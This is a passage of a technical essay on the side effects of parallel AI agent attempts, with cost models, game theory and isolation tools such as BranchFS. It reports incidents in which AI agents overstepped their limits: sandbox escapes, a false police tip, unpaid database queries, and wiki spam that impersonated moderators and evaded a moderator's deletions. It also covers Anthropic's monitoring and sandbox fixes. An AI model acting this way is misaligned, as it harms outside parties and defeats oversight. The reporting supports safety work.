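After the intrusions, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. These attempts are also discarded, and only what the model learns from them is kept. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses in training gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, as Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

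The main addition was a classifier that monitors a run for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, or for unexpected internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A later review can reveal that Claude sent a tip through a police website, but it comes too late to stop the tip from being sent.

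Anthropic also asked its outside testers to change how they set up their runs:

- The sandbox should have no internet connection by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers should confirm that the task is solvable. If a target is offline, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes actions outside the test's scope more likely.
- Prompts should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, whereas the factual statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

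Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the intrusions, and tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat at. It then placed the model in simulated incidents in which another language model played the part of every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. So the chance that an attempt leaves residue depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and a measurement from one model may not hold for another.

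In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public benchmarks offline and stopped running others. It has also built software that blocked every case in the report in tests, but this is weak evidence that it would block unknown cases.

Park explains that evaluators had left the web connected because tasks that ask a model to find obscure information are hard to imitate offline, and because developers who want to compare their scores with a rival's have to run the test in the same way. Evaluators can give up some of these tests for a while, but a service that books hotels for its users has to keep its agents connected to the hotels.

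### Eighteen thousand posts on a volunteers' wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive case. AI agents left about 18,000 posts on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents appear to have come from OpenAI, since they identified themselves as OpenAI's and the site received visits from internet addresses linked to the company.

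The agents were working on timed web-research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search and run experiments but didn't know what the next question would be. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing. In either case, the developers meant the agents to read the web without writing to it.

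The first posts, on May 24, were lists of useful links. On June 16 activity jumped, and the agents began posting messages to one another to ask for answers and pool their results. TechSpot reports around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. In some of the posts, the agents impersonated the site's moderators.

A human moderator was the first person to notice the spam, on June 2. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, spending tens of hours in all. At one stage the moderator was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400. One agent noticed the deletions and made a backup page that the moderator would reach late.

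Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The next day the posts stopped almost completely, and the researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. The moderator, a volunteer who had no part in the runs, spent another five weeks deleting the pages they had left.

Even this clean-up was incomplete, because the wiki keeps a history of most edits. Von Arx and colleagues used that history to rebuild the deleted pages. Almost all of the agents' posts on the site are still available to anyone who looks for them, including other agents.

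Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that the researchers had found agent activity on 12 websites besides the wiki, some of it before and some after the period their first report covered. Fortune's October story also reported that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. According to Business Today, OpenAI has promised to monitor its models more closely.

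### Attempts that read each other's answers

The posts also changed the runs. TechSpot notes that some agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could reply almost at once without doing the research. A score from such a run partly measures what earlier runs had found.

Copying between attempts would undermine the reason for using best-of-n. Suppose each of four attempts has a 60% chance of finding the right answer. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. If the other three copy the first one's answer, the chance is still 60%, and the operator has paid for three extra attempts that can't improve the result. The average score per attempt is 60% in both cases, so the operator couldn't detect the problem from it.

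Copying also misleads the selection step, because a judge that sees four matching answers may take the agreement as a sign that they are right when all four rest on one agent's work. Agents that combine partial findings may do better than any of them would alone, and some systems have agents cooperate for that reason. But the operator then needs to know that they are cooperating, so as not to count their answers as separate evidence.

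Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem when Claude read the git history that earlier attempts had left. The developer could fix that by clearing the history before each run, but OpenAI could not reset the wiki because it belonged to someone else. The agents also didn't need to be running at the same time, because a run could use an answer that another had posted days earlier. Attempts that start from identical snapshots are still not independent if they can all read a page that one of them wrote.

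### Cases from everyday work

Anthropic's October report also covers its own staff's use of Claude. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Several models used free link-shortening services in ways Anthropic hadn't intended. Anthropic's staff noticed this, and the operator of one service, da.gd, also contacted the company. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic hasn't published how much everyday use they came from. They show that the behaviour occurs in everyday use as well as in tests, where a model may have reason to doubt that a website is real.

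All four of Anthropic's categories concern actions that would be wrong even if only one run took them. Best-of-n can also cause side effects when too many runs take the same reasonable action. For example, four coding agents that fix the same bug might each open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a shared repository), and a maintainer would have to read all four and close three.

A review like Anthropic's would probably miss this, because each of the four transcripts shows an agent doing what it should, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. The maintainer sees the four requests together, but a reviewer would first have to group the transcripts by the outside party they affected.

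Collisions between agents are hard to find for the same reason. Coding agents often work in separate copies of a repository but share one database. If one agent renames a column, its transcript records a normal change, while another agent's transcript records only an unexplained error and whatever that agent did to get around it.

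## How side effects change the value of extra attempts

Wang and colleagues' formula for best-of-n takes the maximum of the scores and leaves out the side effects of the losing runs. When those are counted, each extra attempt still raises the chance of success, but beyond some number its expected harm outweighs that benefit.

### The best number of attempts

Suppose a good trip plan is worth V = $100 to the traveller, and each attempt has a chance p = 0.3 of producing one. Each losing attempt leaves residue that costs c, such as a cancellation fee or the time a receptionist spends on a pointless email. At least one of n attempts succeeds with probability S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In that case the traveller gains V and the other n − 1 attempts cost c each, including any that also succeeded, since nobody needs a second room. If every attempt fails, all n cost c. On average, n attempts are therefore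 worth

V·S − c(n − 1)·S − cn(1 − S) = (V + c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) − cn

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Value at c = $0 | Value at c = $5 | Value at c = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | $30.0 | $26.5 | $16.0 |
| 2 | 51.0% | $51.0 | $43.6 | $21.2 |
| 4 | 76.0% | $76.0 | $59.8 | $11.2 |
| 6 | 88.2% | $88.2 | $62.6 | −$14.1 |
| 8 | 94.2% | $94.2 | $58.9 | −$46.9 |
| 16 | 99.7% | $99.7 | $24.7 | −$200.4 |

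The best number of attempts, n, is 6 at c = 5 and 2 at c = 20. At c = 0 there is no best n, because every extra attempt adds some value.

After n attempts, one more helps only if all n failed and the new one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. The extra attempt is worth running if p(1 − p)ⁿ(V + c) exceeds c. At c = $5, the sixth attempt adds 29 cents on average and the seventh loses $1.29. When c is between about $27 and $43, a single attempt is best. Above that, even one attempt loses money on average.

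Compute costs also limit n, but much less tightly. Behavior Judge averaged $0.72 per attempt, and at that price an operator who counts only compute would run 11 attempts for a $100 prize. If each discarded attempt also costs the hotel $5, every attempt after the sixth does more harm than good, but the operator isn't billed for the hotel's loss.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed independently and with the same probability. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance per attempt on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half. The average is still 30%, but at c = 5 the best n drops to 3 and is worth $34. This is because repeated attempts at an impossible task leave residue and never succeed. An operator who saw the 30% average and ran six attempts would get $22.

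It also assumes that the selector picks a successful attempt whenever there is one. Behavior Judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts only about four times in five on tasks with mixed results. If the selector picks a success that often, the best n at c = 5 is 5, worth about $45. At c = 20, the best choice is a single attempt, which needs no selector.

Finally, c may change as n grows. One surplus hold has little effect on a hotel with three free rooms, but a third hold makes it turn people away.

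### Rare harm

Some side effects are unlikely but serious, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing such harm, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts causes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The calculation includes all 16 attempts because the winning one can cause harm too.

The chances of success and harm grow at different rates as the number of attempts increases. Going from eight attempts to 16 raises the chance of success by 5.5 percentage points, from 94.2% to 99.7%, but raises the chance of harm by 7.2 points, from 7.7% to 14.9%.

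A 1% chance of a $500 loss costs $5 per attempt on average, so it has almost the same effect in the formula as a certain $5 fee. The two are equal only to someone who doesn't mind an occasional large loss, and the person who suffers the loss may not be the one who chose n. An operator can instead cap the total chance of harm. With a 1% chance per attempt, a 5% cap allows five attempts.

Either approach requires knowing the rate, and low rates are hard to measure. An agent that causes harm in 1% of its runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without causing any. It takes about 300 runs without harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

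### Searching one attempt at a time

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a known fee for opening it. She opens them one at a time, may stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman showed that the searcher needs only one number for each box, its reservation price, which is the reward she would already need to have for opening the box to break even. She opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when her best reward exceeds the reservation prices of all the boxes still closed. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is R − c/p.

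For agents, each attempt corresponds to a box. Pandora pays for every box, including the one she keeps, whereas the winning attempt's external effects are wanted and cost nothing extra. Adding c to the prize corrects for this, so the reservation price is V + c − c/p. With an endless supply of identical boxes, this is also the average value of the whole search. For the trip, that value is $88.3 at c = 5 and $53.3 at c = 20, compared with $62.6 and $21.2 for the best parallel batch.

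The gain comes from stopping at the first success, which leaves an average of 2.3 failed attempts, compared with 5.1 discarded attempts for a batch of six. The search takes longer, though, averaging 3.3 attempts, or about 50 minutes at Behavior Judge's 15 minutes each. Running attempts in pairs until one succeeds takes about half an hour and is worth $85.4 at c = 5 and $41.6 at c = 20, so a little parallelism keeps most of the benefit.

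Researchers have already used Weitzman's rule to save compute. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) generated a model's answers one at a time, scored each with a reward model, and stopped at a threshold learned during the process. Their method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that an ideal sequential rule that ranks answers by percentile could save a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) of best-of-N's answers, which is 45% at N = 10 and always less than half. Both studies concern text, but when agents act on outside services, generating fewer attempts would also reduce residue.

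A search that stops at the first success must be able to recognise success without comparing attempts. Much of Behavior Judge's strength comes from comparing attempts with one another, which a sequential search can't do in the same way. Without a reliable test for success, a sequential search might stop at a bad plan, or reject a good one and leave more side effects behind as it continues.

Weitzman's theory also gives bad outcomes too little weight when attempts have side effects. The reservation price doesn't depend on how bad the low rewards are, because Pandora can ignore a poor box once she has opened it. For the same reason, the rule favours boxes with widely varying rewards. But an agent can't ignore a bad attempt that has already emailed a customer, so the damage has to count as part of the fee.

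In a footnote, Weitzman suggests reading one of the model's terms as the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophe that wipes out all the rewards and ends the search. For example, a booking site might block the traveller's account after too many suspicious holds. But a 1% chance of such a catastrophe lowers the reservation price at c = 5 only from $88.3 to $85.3, because Pandora can lose no more than her own prize, a limit that doesn't apply to harm to other people.

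He also left parallel search and correlated rewards out of the model, saying both were hard to handle. The comparison with parallel batches above therefore relies on the simple formula for n attempts, which assumes independence.

### An attempt that may not be kept

So far we have assumed that the operator chooses the number of attempts, n, and that each attempt has a fixed cost. In practice, many of an attempt's costs depend on what it chooses to do while it runs. An attempt usually doesn't know whether others are running, and it can't know whether the system will keep it.

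Suppose success is worth $100, and an agent can buy a $6 report on local hotels that raises an attempt's chance of success from 30% to 40%. For a single attempt, the report is worth buying because it adds $10 of expected value. If four identical attempts are made and a report is bought for each, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 76.0% to 87.0%. That increase is worth about $11, but the four reports cost $24.

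The report isn't worth buying for even one of the four attempts. The extra ten points it gives that attempt matter only if the other three fail, which happens 34% of the time, so a single report is worth $3.43. With three attempts, it is worth $4.90, still less than its price.

An attempt that acts as if it will be chosen can reach the wrong answer when its side effects remain after its branch is discarded. The reasoning that its actions count only if the system chooses it is valid for effects that disappear with the branch. For example, suppose the step is free but leaves the workspace in a mess, and the user must spend $6 worth of time tidying the copy they keep. If all four attempts take the step, the gain is still $11 and the average cost is about $5, because the other copies disappear and the user has at most one mess to tidy.

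The argument fails for the report because the report does harm even when the attempt that made it loses. The average harm from an external effect includes both the cases where the attempt wins and the cases where it loses, and the argument leaves out the losing cases. With four evenly matched attempts, those account for at least three-quarters of the total. The argument also exaggerates the benefit, since the chosen attempt may have beaten another that would have succeeded without the report.

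The operator also has to choose between improving each attempt and making more attempts. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared the two on 216 competitive programming problems. Asking a model for many independent solutions solved more problems per dollar than running an agent that could test and debug its code. They also proved that, with a large fixed budget, the best method is the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is here the full cost of one attempt.

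By that measure, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth a 43% increase in cost per attempt. A $6 report is therefore a better buy than more attempts only if each attempt already costs more than about $14. Compute alone costs far less than that. With $20 of residue per attempt, the report is worth buying: two attempts with a report each are worth $24.80, compared with $21.20 for two without. When residue is expensive, it is better to make fewer attempts and take more care with each.

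### Sending exactly one email

Some actions are useful once and harmful when repeated. Suppose the hotel needs one email about the traveller's late arrival, and n identical attempts are running that can't communicate with each other. The hotel gets n emails if the instructions are to send it, and none if the instructions are not to.

The attempts can do better by deciding at random whether to send the email. If each of n attempts independently sends it with probability q, exactly one email goes out with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. This probability is highest at q = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The maximum is 50% for two attempts, 42% for four and 39% for ten, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. With four attempts and q = 1/4, the hotel gets no email 32% of the time and more than one 26% of the time.

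If sending any number of duplicates does as much harm as sending a single email does good, each attempt should be less likely to send. With four attempts, the best probability of sending, q, is then 1/7 for each attempt, and exactly one email goes out 36% of the time.

If the system waits to send the email until it has chosen a winner, exactly one email goes out, and it describes the winning plan. The operator could instead number the attempts and let only the first one send an email. That also guarantees a single email, but with four evenly matched attempts, the first one loses three times out of four, and its email may then give the arrival time from a plan that nobody uses.

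*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share one goal and must follow the same rule. In its example, two identical taxis must each choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The team earns 2 if they split up and 1 if they make the same choice. The best shared rule is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can raise that average by changing only its own choice, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium.

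The same holds for the email. If the other three attempts each send with probability 1/4, the chance of exactly one email is 42% whether or not the fourth sends. But Emmons and colleagues also showed that when the best shared rule involves chance, members can do better by changing together and taking different roles. Numbering the attempts is one way to do this.

### The absent-minded driver

The attempts' situation resembles a puzzle about memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second highway exit to get home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

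Before he sets off, the driver knows he will do the same thing at both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, so he plans to keep driving and gets 1. If he can choose at random, he does better by exiting with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives him 4/3 on average.

At the acting stage he reaches an exit. If he planned to keep driving, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average. That is more than the 1 he expected, so he wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing new.

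A driver who passes two exits resembles two attempts running at once, because the same rule governs both decisions and whoever makes one can't tell which of the two it is. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's older reading of such problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation of many agents with the same interests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a team that can't communicate as a single forgetful player.

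The replies to the puzzle disagree about what the driver controls when he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, find no paradox, because in their view he controls only his action at the exit where he is and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to exit at the other one with probability 1/3, exiting now and driving on are both worth 8/5. So although he reasons differently at the exit than when planning, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

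Piccione and Rubinstein review this and other replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents and reaches the same probability of 1/3. Barton Lipman describes a driver who assumes that whatever rule he picks now will also apply at any later exit. The only rule such a driver would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the planning stage, that rule is worth about 1.19, less than the best plan's 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver's situation allows more than one reasonable analysis, though they call sticking to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

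With parallel attempts, the operator has the planning-stage view because it sets one rule for all n attempts before they start. This view gives the answers already derived, which are to buy no reports and to send the email with probability 1/n.

The acting-stage view is the view of a single attempt partway through its run. If the attempt knows that three others exist and takes their behaviour as given, it agrees with the plan in both examples. But it can also agree with a bad plan. If all four attempts are going to send the email, one staying silent still leaves three emails, so no attempt can fix the problem alone. An attempt can avoid this by assuming that every other attempt will decide as it does. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) calls this idea co-action. The attempt then compares all four sending with none sending, or considers letting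 chance decide, and reaches the operator's answer.

Neither version helps an attempt that thinks it is alone, since it will buy the report and send the email. Unlike the driver's forgetfulness, which is part of the puzzle, this ignorance is the operator's choice. Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver any outside aid to memory, but an operator can tell each attempt how many others are running and which number it has, or can hold back the email so that no attempt has to decide whether to send it.

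The best plan is hard to work out in advance when attempts face many such decisions. Tewolde and colleagues note that even approximating it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In their tests, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. They therefore look for rules that no single change of action would improve. Programs can find such rules much faster, but these rules may include bad plans like the one with four emails. This difficulty is a practical reason to hold back actions with side effects whenever possible, since the attempts then have nothing to coordinate.

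### A ban or a price

All the arithmetic above requires a price for residue. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, computes prices in detail but refuses to apply them to some actions.

The method speeds up workflows in which each step needs the result of the step before. While one step is still running, the software guesses its result and starts the next step early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the early work and runs the step again, so a wrong guess is a losing branch. The software starts early only if

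P·L − (1 − P)·C ≥ (1 − α)·C

where P is the probability that the guess is right, L is the value of the time saved, and C is the cost of the wasted tokens. The operator sets α between 0, to save money, and 1, to save time. In one of Fareed's examples, a right guess saves five seconds worth 5 cents, a wrong guess wastes 1.65 cents, and guesses are right 73% of the time. The left side is 3.2 cents, and with α at 0.5 the right side is 0.8 cents, so the software goes ahead.

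Before applying this rule, the software checks whether the step is admissible. It must meet at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects, as when it only generates text or looks something up.
- Running it again overwrites the first result instead of adding a second one, for example because both runs update the same database record.
- The software can hold its external effects back until it has checked the guess.

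A step that fails all three, such as one that immediately sends an email or charges a card, "must not be speculated, regardless of EV", where EV is the expected value on the left side of the rule. Fareed argues that rerunning the step doesn't unsend an email, and that the term (1 − P)·C doesn't include the damage. *AOSpec* (2026), which also starts tool calls early, likewise excludes effects that it can't isolate.

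The formula leaves out the cost Fareed points to. If E is the damage from a wrongly sent email, it can be added to C in the term for wrong guesses. In the example above, the software should then go ahead only if E is below about 9 cents. If E is $1, the guess must be right 96% of the time. For savings of a few seconds, a realistic value for E and a ban nearly always lead to the same decision, and the ban is simpler.

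Best-of-n can have much larger prizes, and then banning side effects and charging for them can give very different results. Suppose the agent must hold a room to find out whether the hotel really has one, and a surplus hold lapses after ten minutes and costs the hotel $1 on average. The hold meets none of Fareed's conditions, because it has an external effect, nothing overwrites it, and it can't wait. If branches that may lose can't place holds, the operator gets only one attempt, worth about $29. If the operator instead pays $1 for each surplus hold, ten attempts are worth about $88.

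The case for a ban is that estimates of c are often wrong and the mistakes are expensive. An operator who thinks c is $5 when it is really $20 will run six attempts and lose $14 on average, while expecting to gain $63. The people harmed have no say in the estimate, and the operator may learn of the damage late, as with the police tip, or never. Several hundred runs without harm can show that harm is rare, but not how bad it will be when it happens.

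A ban also does little harm when the action can wait, because the software still carries it out later. *SPECMEM* (2026) measured this in a simulation of tool calls that software drafts and then verifies. Carrying out every accepted draft immediately led to 124 wrong irreversible actions. Acting only on drafts the software was confident about reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Blocking all unsafe calls until after verification necessarily reduced it to zero. This delayed about 41 correct actions in each stream of 400 calls, while about 214 safe ones still ran early.

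A ban therefore makes sense for irreversible actions that can wait, and for actions whose worst outcome nobody can estimate. If nobody can estimate the worst outcome but the action can't wait, the operator can still run a single attempt, perhaps with a person approving the action. A price suits small, fairly predictable effects, such as fees and holds that lapse. It also covers the load that surplus requests put on websites, which Fareed's conditions treat as free.

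Both approaches depend on knowing what each tool does. The gate in *SPECMEM* relies on the annotations that tools declare, so it is only as reliable as those annotations. If it used `destructiveHint`, it could let emails through, and a list of side-effect penalties based on the same hint would assign emails a penalty of zero.

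## Copying local state with snapshots and forks

Banning or penalizing side effects works only if the operator knows what each tool does. Copying doesn't require that knowledge for effects on the agent's own machine. If every branch works on its own copy of the files, deleting the copy removes a command's effects, whether it edited one line or wiped a directory. In the formula for the best number of attempts, n, this reduces c to zero, so only compute limits n.

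Full copies are slow to make and mostly wasted, since a branch usually changes very little. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that one step of a tree search on code repairs changed on average about 12% of the running program's memory and 0.005% of the data on disk. Copy-on-write systems avoid this waste by sharing one copy among all branches and duplicating only what a branch changes.

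### How BranchFS forks a workspace

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system for Linux. Suppose three branches each try to fix the same bug in a hotel's booking software. BranchFS handles them as follows:

1. It freezes the original workspace (the "origin"), so that nobody can change it while branches exist, and gives each branch an empty layer.
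2. When a branch reads a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own layer, then in the layers of any parent branches, and finally in the origin.
3. The first time a branch changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's layer and makes the change there.
4. When a branch deletes a file, BranchFS puts a deletion marker, or "tombstone", in the branch's layer. Later searches stop at the marker and report that the file doesn't exist.
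5. When a branch commits, BranchFS applies its deletions to the parent and then copies over its changed files. The parent receives all of these changes or none. BranchFS also raises a counter on the parent, which invalidates every sibling.
6. When a branch aborts, BranchFS throws away its layer. The parent and the siblings carry on as before.

Freezing the origin ensures that the winner's changes always apply cleanly, but the user can't edit the workspace in the meantime. Invalidating the siblings prevents a slower branch from committing later and overwriting the winner's files with versions based on the old code. A branch can also fork again, and its sub-branches then commit to it instead of the origin, as tree search requires.

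BranchFS creates a branch by adding an empty layer, so this took about as long in a workspace of 10,000 files (310 microseconds) as in one of 100 (292 microseconds). Committing took 317 microseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Wang and Zheng call this evaluation preliminary. Each figure is the median of ten trials on one laptop processor, and they timed the file system without agents. But a single model call takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so BranchFS could be many times slower without noticeably delaying an agent.

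A branch can also change files outside its copy through symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If a link gives the full path of a file outside the workspace, BranchFS follows it to the real file, which sibling branches may also use.

### Running programs and the proposed `branch()` call

Branches also start programs, such as test servers or package installers, that must be stopped when the branch is discarded. Linux can stop a group of processes together, but a process can leave its group and keep running. One branch's test runner could also kill another branch's test runner.

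Wang and Zheng propose a new system call, `branch()`. (A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.) One call would start n processes, each with its own view of the files, and allow only one to commit. The kernel would then stop the others and everything they had started. Options would let the caller also copy the program's memory and prevent the processes from sending signals to each other.

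Most of these protections already exist separately, but a program has to set them up one after another, and a process can escape between two steps. Wang and Zheng argue that only the kernel can set them all up at once. They haven't implemented `branch()`, so their measurements don't show how well it would work.

Neither BranchFS nor `branch()` covers the network, so aborting a branch doesn't recall the emails it has sent.

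### First to finish or highest score

In BranchFS, the first branch to commit wins. Wang and Zheng's Python library builds two selection rules on top of this. `Speculate` commits the first branch that succeeds and drops the rest, while `BestOfN` lets every branch finish and then commits the one with the highest score.

In the earlier example, five runs scored 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If a score of at least 5 passes the project's tests, and faster runs are no better or worse than slower ones, the first run to pass scores 7 on average, while the best of the five scores 9. Picking the best requires running all five to completion. If passing the tests is all that matters, both methods succeed equally often, and taking the first run to pass uses less time and compute.

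The first rule relies more on the test. A branch that disables the failing check instead of fixing the bug may pass within a minute and win before a careful branch finishes. With the second rule, a judge at least sees both branches.

Stopping the losing attempts midway is harmless as long as each one has changed only its own layer, because any half-written files are discarded with the rest of that layer.

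### What each kind of copy leaves out

Many developers use tools they already have instead of a branching file system. Programmers often give each coding agent a git worktree, an additional working folder attached to the same repository. Others copy a container (an isolated package of files and programs that shares the host's kernel) or save a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. Some databases can also be forked.

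DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, points out that saving a container keeps edited files and installed packages but loses running services, background jobs and terminal state. Virtual machine snapshots capture much more, but they include a complete operating system that the agent's task may not need. The times in the first three rows below are from Dong and colleagues, and the last is from *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

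| Method | What each branch gets | What it leaves out | Time to save or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Its own project files and Git branch | Running programs, databases, network ports, shared caches | 0.1–1 s |
| Container commit | All files in the container, including installed packages | Running programs and the terminal session | 0.05–10 s |
| Virtual machine snapshot | Memory and running programs, plus the disk if the system saves that too | Anything outside the machine | 0.2–2 s |
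| Database branch | Its own version of the tables | Files and programs outside the database | Seconds or minutes on many systems |

Restoring only the files or only the running program can leave the two inconsistent. Dong and colleagues explain that if a system restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program encounters files that have changed since it last read them. Their system, DeltaBox, saves both together, and when it rolls back it restores the files before it lets the program continue. Its checkpoints take about 11 milliseconds and its rollbacks about 2 milliseconds. In a tree search on programming tasks, saving and restoring state took 39–51% of the total time with existing methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

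DAPLab tested partial copies of local state on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Taking the best of 20 separate runs solved just under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Tree search did about as well when it restored only files, and worse when it restored files and memory but not the terminal session, partly because the missing session confused the agent. With DAPLab's Waypoint, which restores all three, the same search matched the 20 runs in under ten minutes and then solved more tasks. These results come from one chart in a blog post by Waypoint's developers, so the size of the gain is less certain than the reason for it.

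A more complete snapshot copies more of the agent's access to the outside world. If the agent logs in to a traveller's hotel account before the fork, a virtual machine snapshot copies the login to every branch. Each branch can then book rooms as that customer, whereas a branch starting from a bare worktree would have to log in first.

### Four worktrees and one database

Suppose four agents work on the hotel's booking software, each in its own worktree. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes worktrees as isolating file edits. But the software also needs a database, whose address is in a settings file. Copying that file copies the address but not the database, so all four agents use the same database.

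The third agent decides that the column `arrival` should be called `check_in`. It renames the column in the database (a change that programmers call a migration), updates its own code and passes its tests. The other three agents' tests start to fail, because their code still asks for `arrival`. This can go wrong in two ways:

- The selection step sees one branch that passes and three that fail, and picks the third, even if another branch had a better fix.
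- The selection step rejects the third branch for some other reason and keeps the first. Deleting the third worktree removes the new code but not the new column name, so the winning code doesn't work with the database.

Developers run into conflicts between agents that work in separate worktrees but share ports or databases. In Chirico's *Claude Code Loves Worktrees. Your Infrastructure Doesn't*, a developer describes three agents in three worktrees whose problems included clashing network ports and a migration that corrupted a shared database. *Extending Claude Code Worktrees for True Database Isolation* (2026) describes two agents that run tests at the same time, insert conflicting data and get test failures with no obvious cause. The open-source project Kolibri's *Multi-Agent / Multi-Worktree Setup* tells developers to give each agent its own data folder and ports. OpenReplay, a software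 company, advises a separate database for each worktree before an agent runs migrations.

Worktrees also share the repository's history, so agents that can read their siblings' commits are no longer independent.

### Forking the database too

The database company Neon recommends pairing each worktree with its own branch of the database. This solves the problem above, because the third agent would rename the column only in its own branch. Existing products can often handle a handful of branches.

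Tree search needs far more branches. *BranchBench* (Ang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents repeatedly fork a database, change it, evaluate the result, and keep or discard the branch. One task may create thousands of short-lived branches, while earlier database benchmarks assume only one. None of the five systems tested completed the benchmark. In a search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL, a database with Git-style branches, completed 17% in two hours because reads slowed as branches accumulated.

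These limits seem to come from designs meant for a few long-lived branches, not from anything inherent in databases. *Git4Data* (2026) reports that a newer database ran four of BranchBench's workflows, including tree search, with five agents on about 47 million rows. With ten times as much data, the tree search still took under 40 seconds once the system had warmed up.

Even a perfect database fork has to stay consistent with the programs that use it. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent inspects a database from a Python session and then tries different table designs. If the system forks only the database, the Python session holds outdated information about the tables. If it forks only the Python session, the branches all write to the same database. The system therefore has to fork both at the same moment, which it can do only for databases it controls, and not for the hotel's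 real reservation system, which another company runs.

### What branching buys when the copy is complete

For many programming tasks, the copy contains everything a branch changes. *Parallel Environments for Agents* (Tan, Zhang and Zaharia, 2026) presents ParallelEnv, which stores an agent's progress as a graph of immutable snapshots. A scheduler picks a snapshot, starts a container or virtual machine from it and lets the agent try something. The result becomes a new snapshot that other branches can start from.

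On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, ParallelEnv solved 48% of tasks at a cost of $0.50. Agents that followed a single path with the same compute budget solved 15 percentage points fewer. One likely reason is that branches share their early work. An agent that has found the faulty module can try three repairs from there, while three separate runs would each have to find the module first.

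The result comes from a conference demonstration and covers a single benchmark, but it is consistent with the earlier gains from tree search on copied websites. It also shows that an operator who runs only one attempt at such a task gives up those 15 points without avoiding any side effects, because a discarded repair leaves nothing behind.

### TomasuLLM's private overlays

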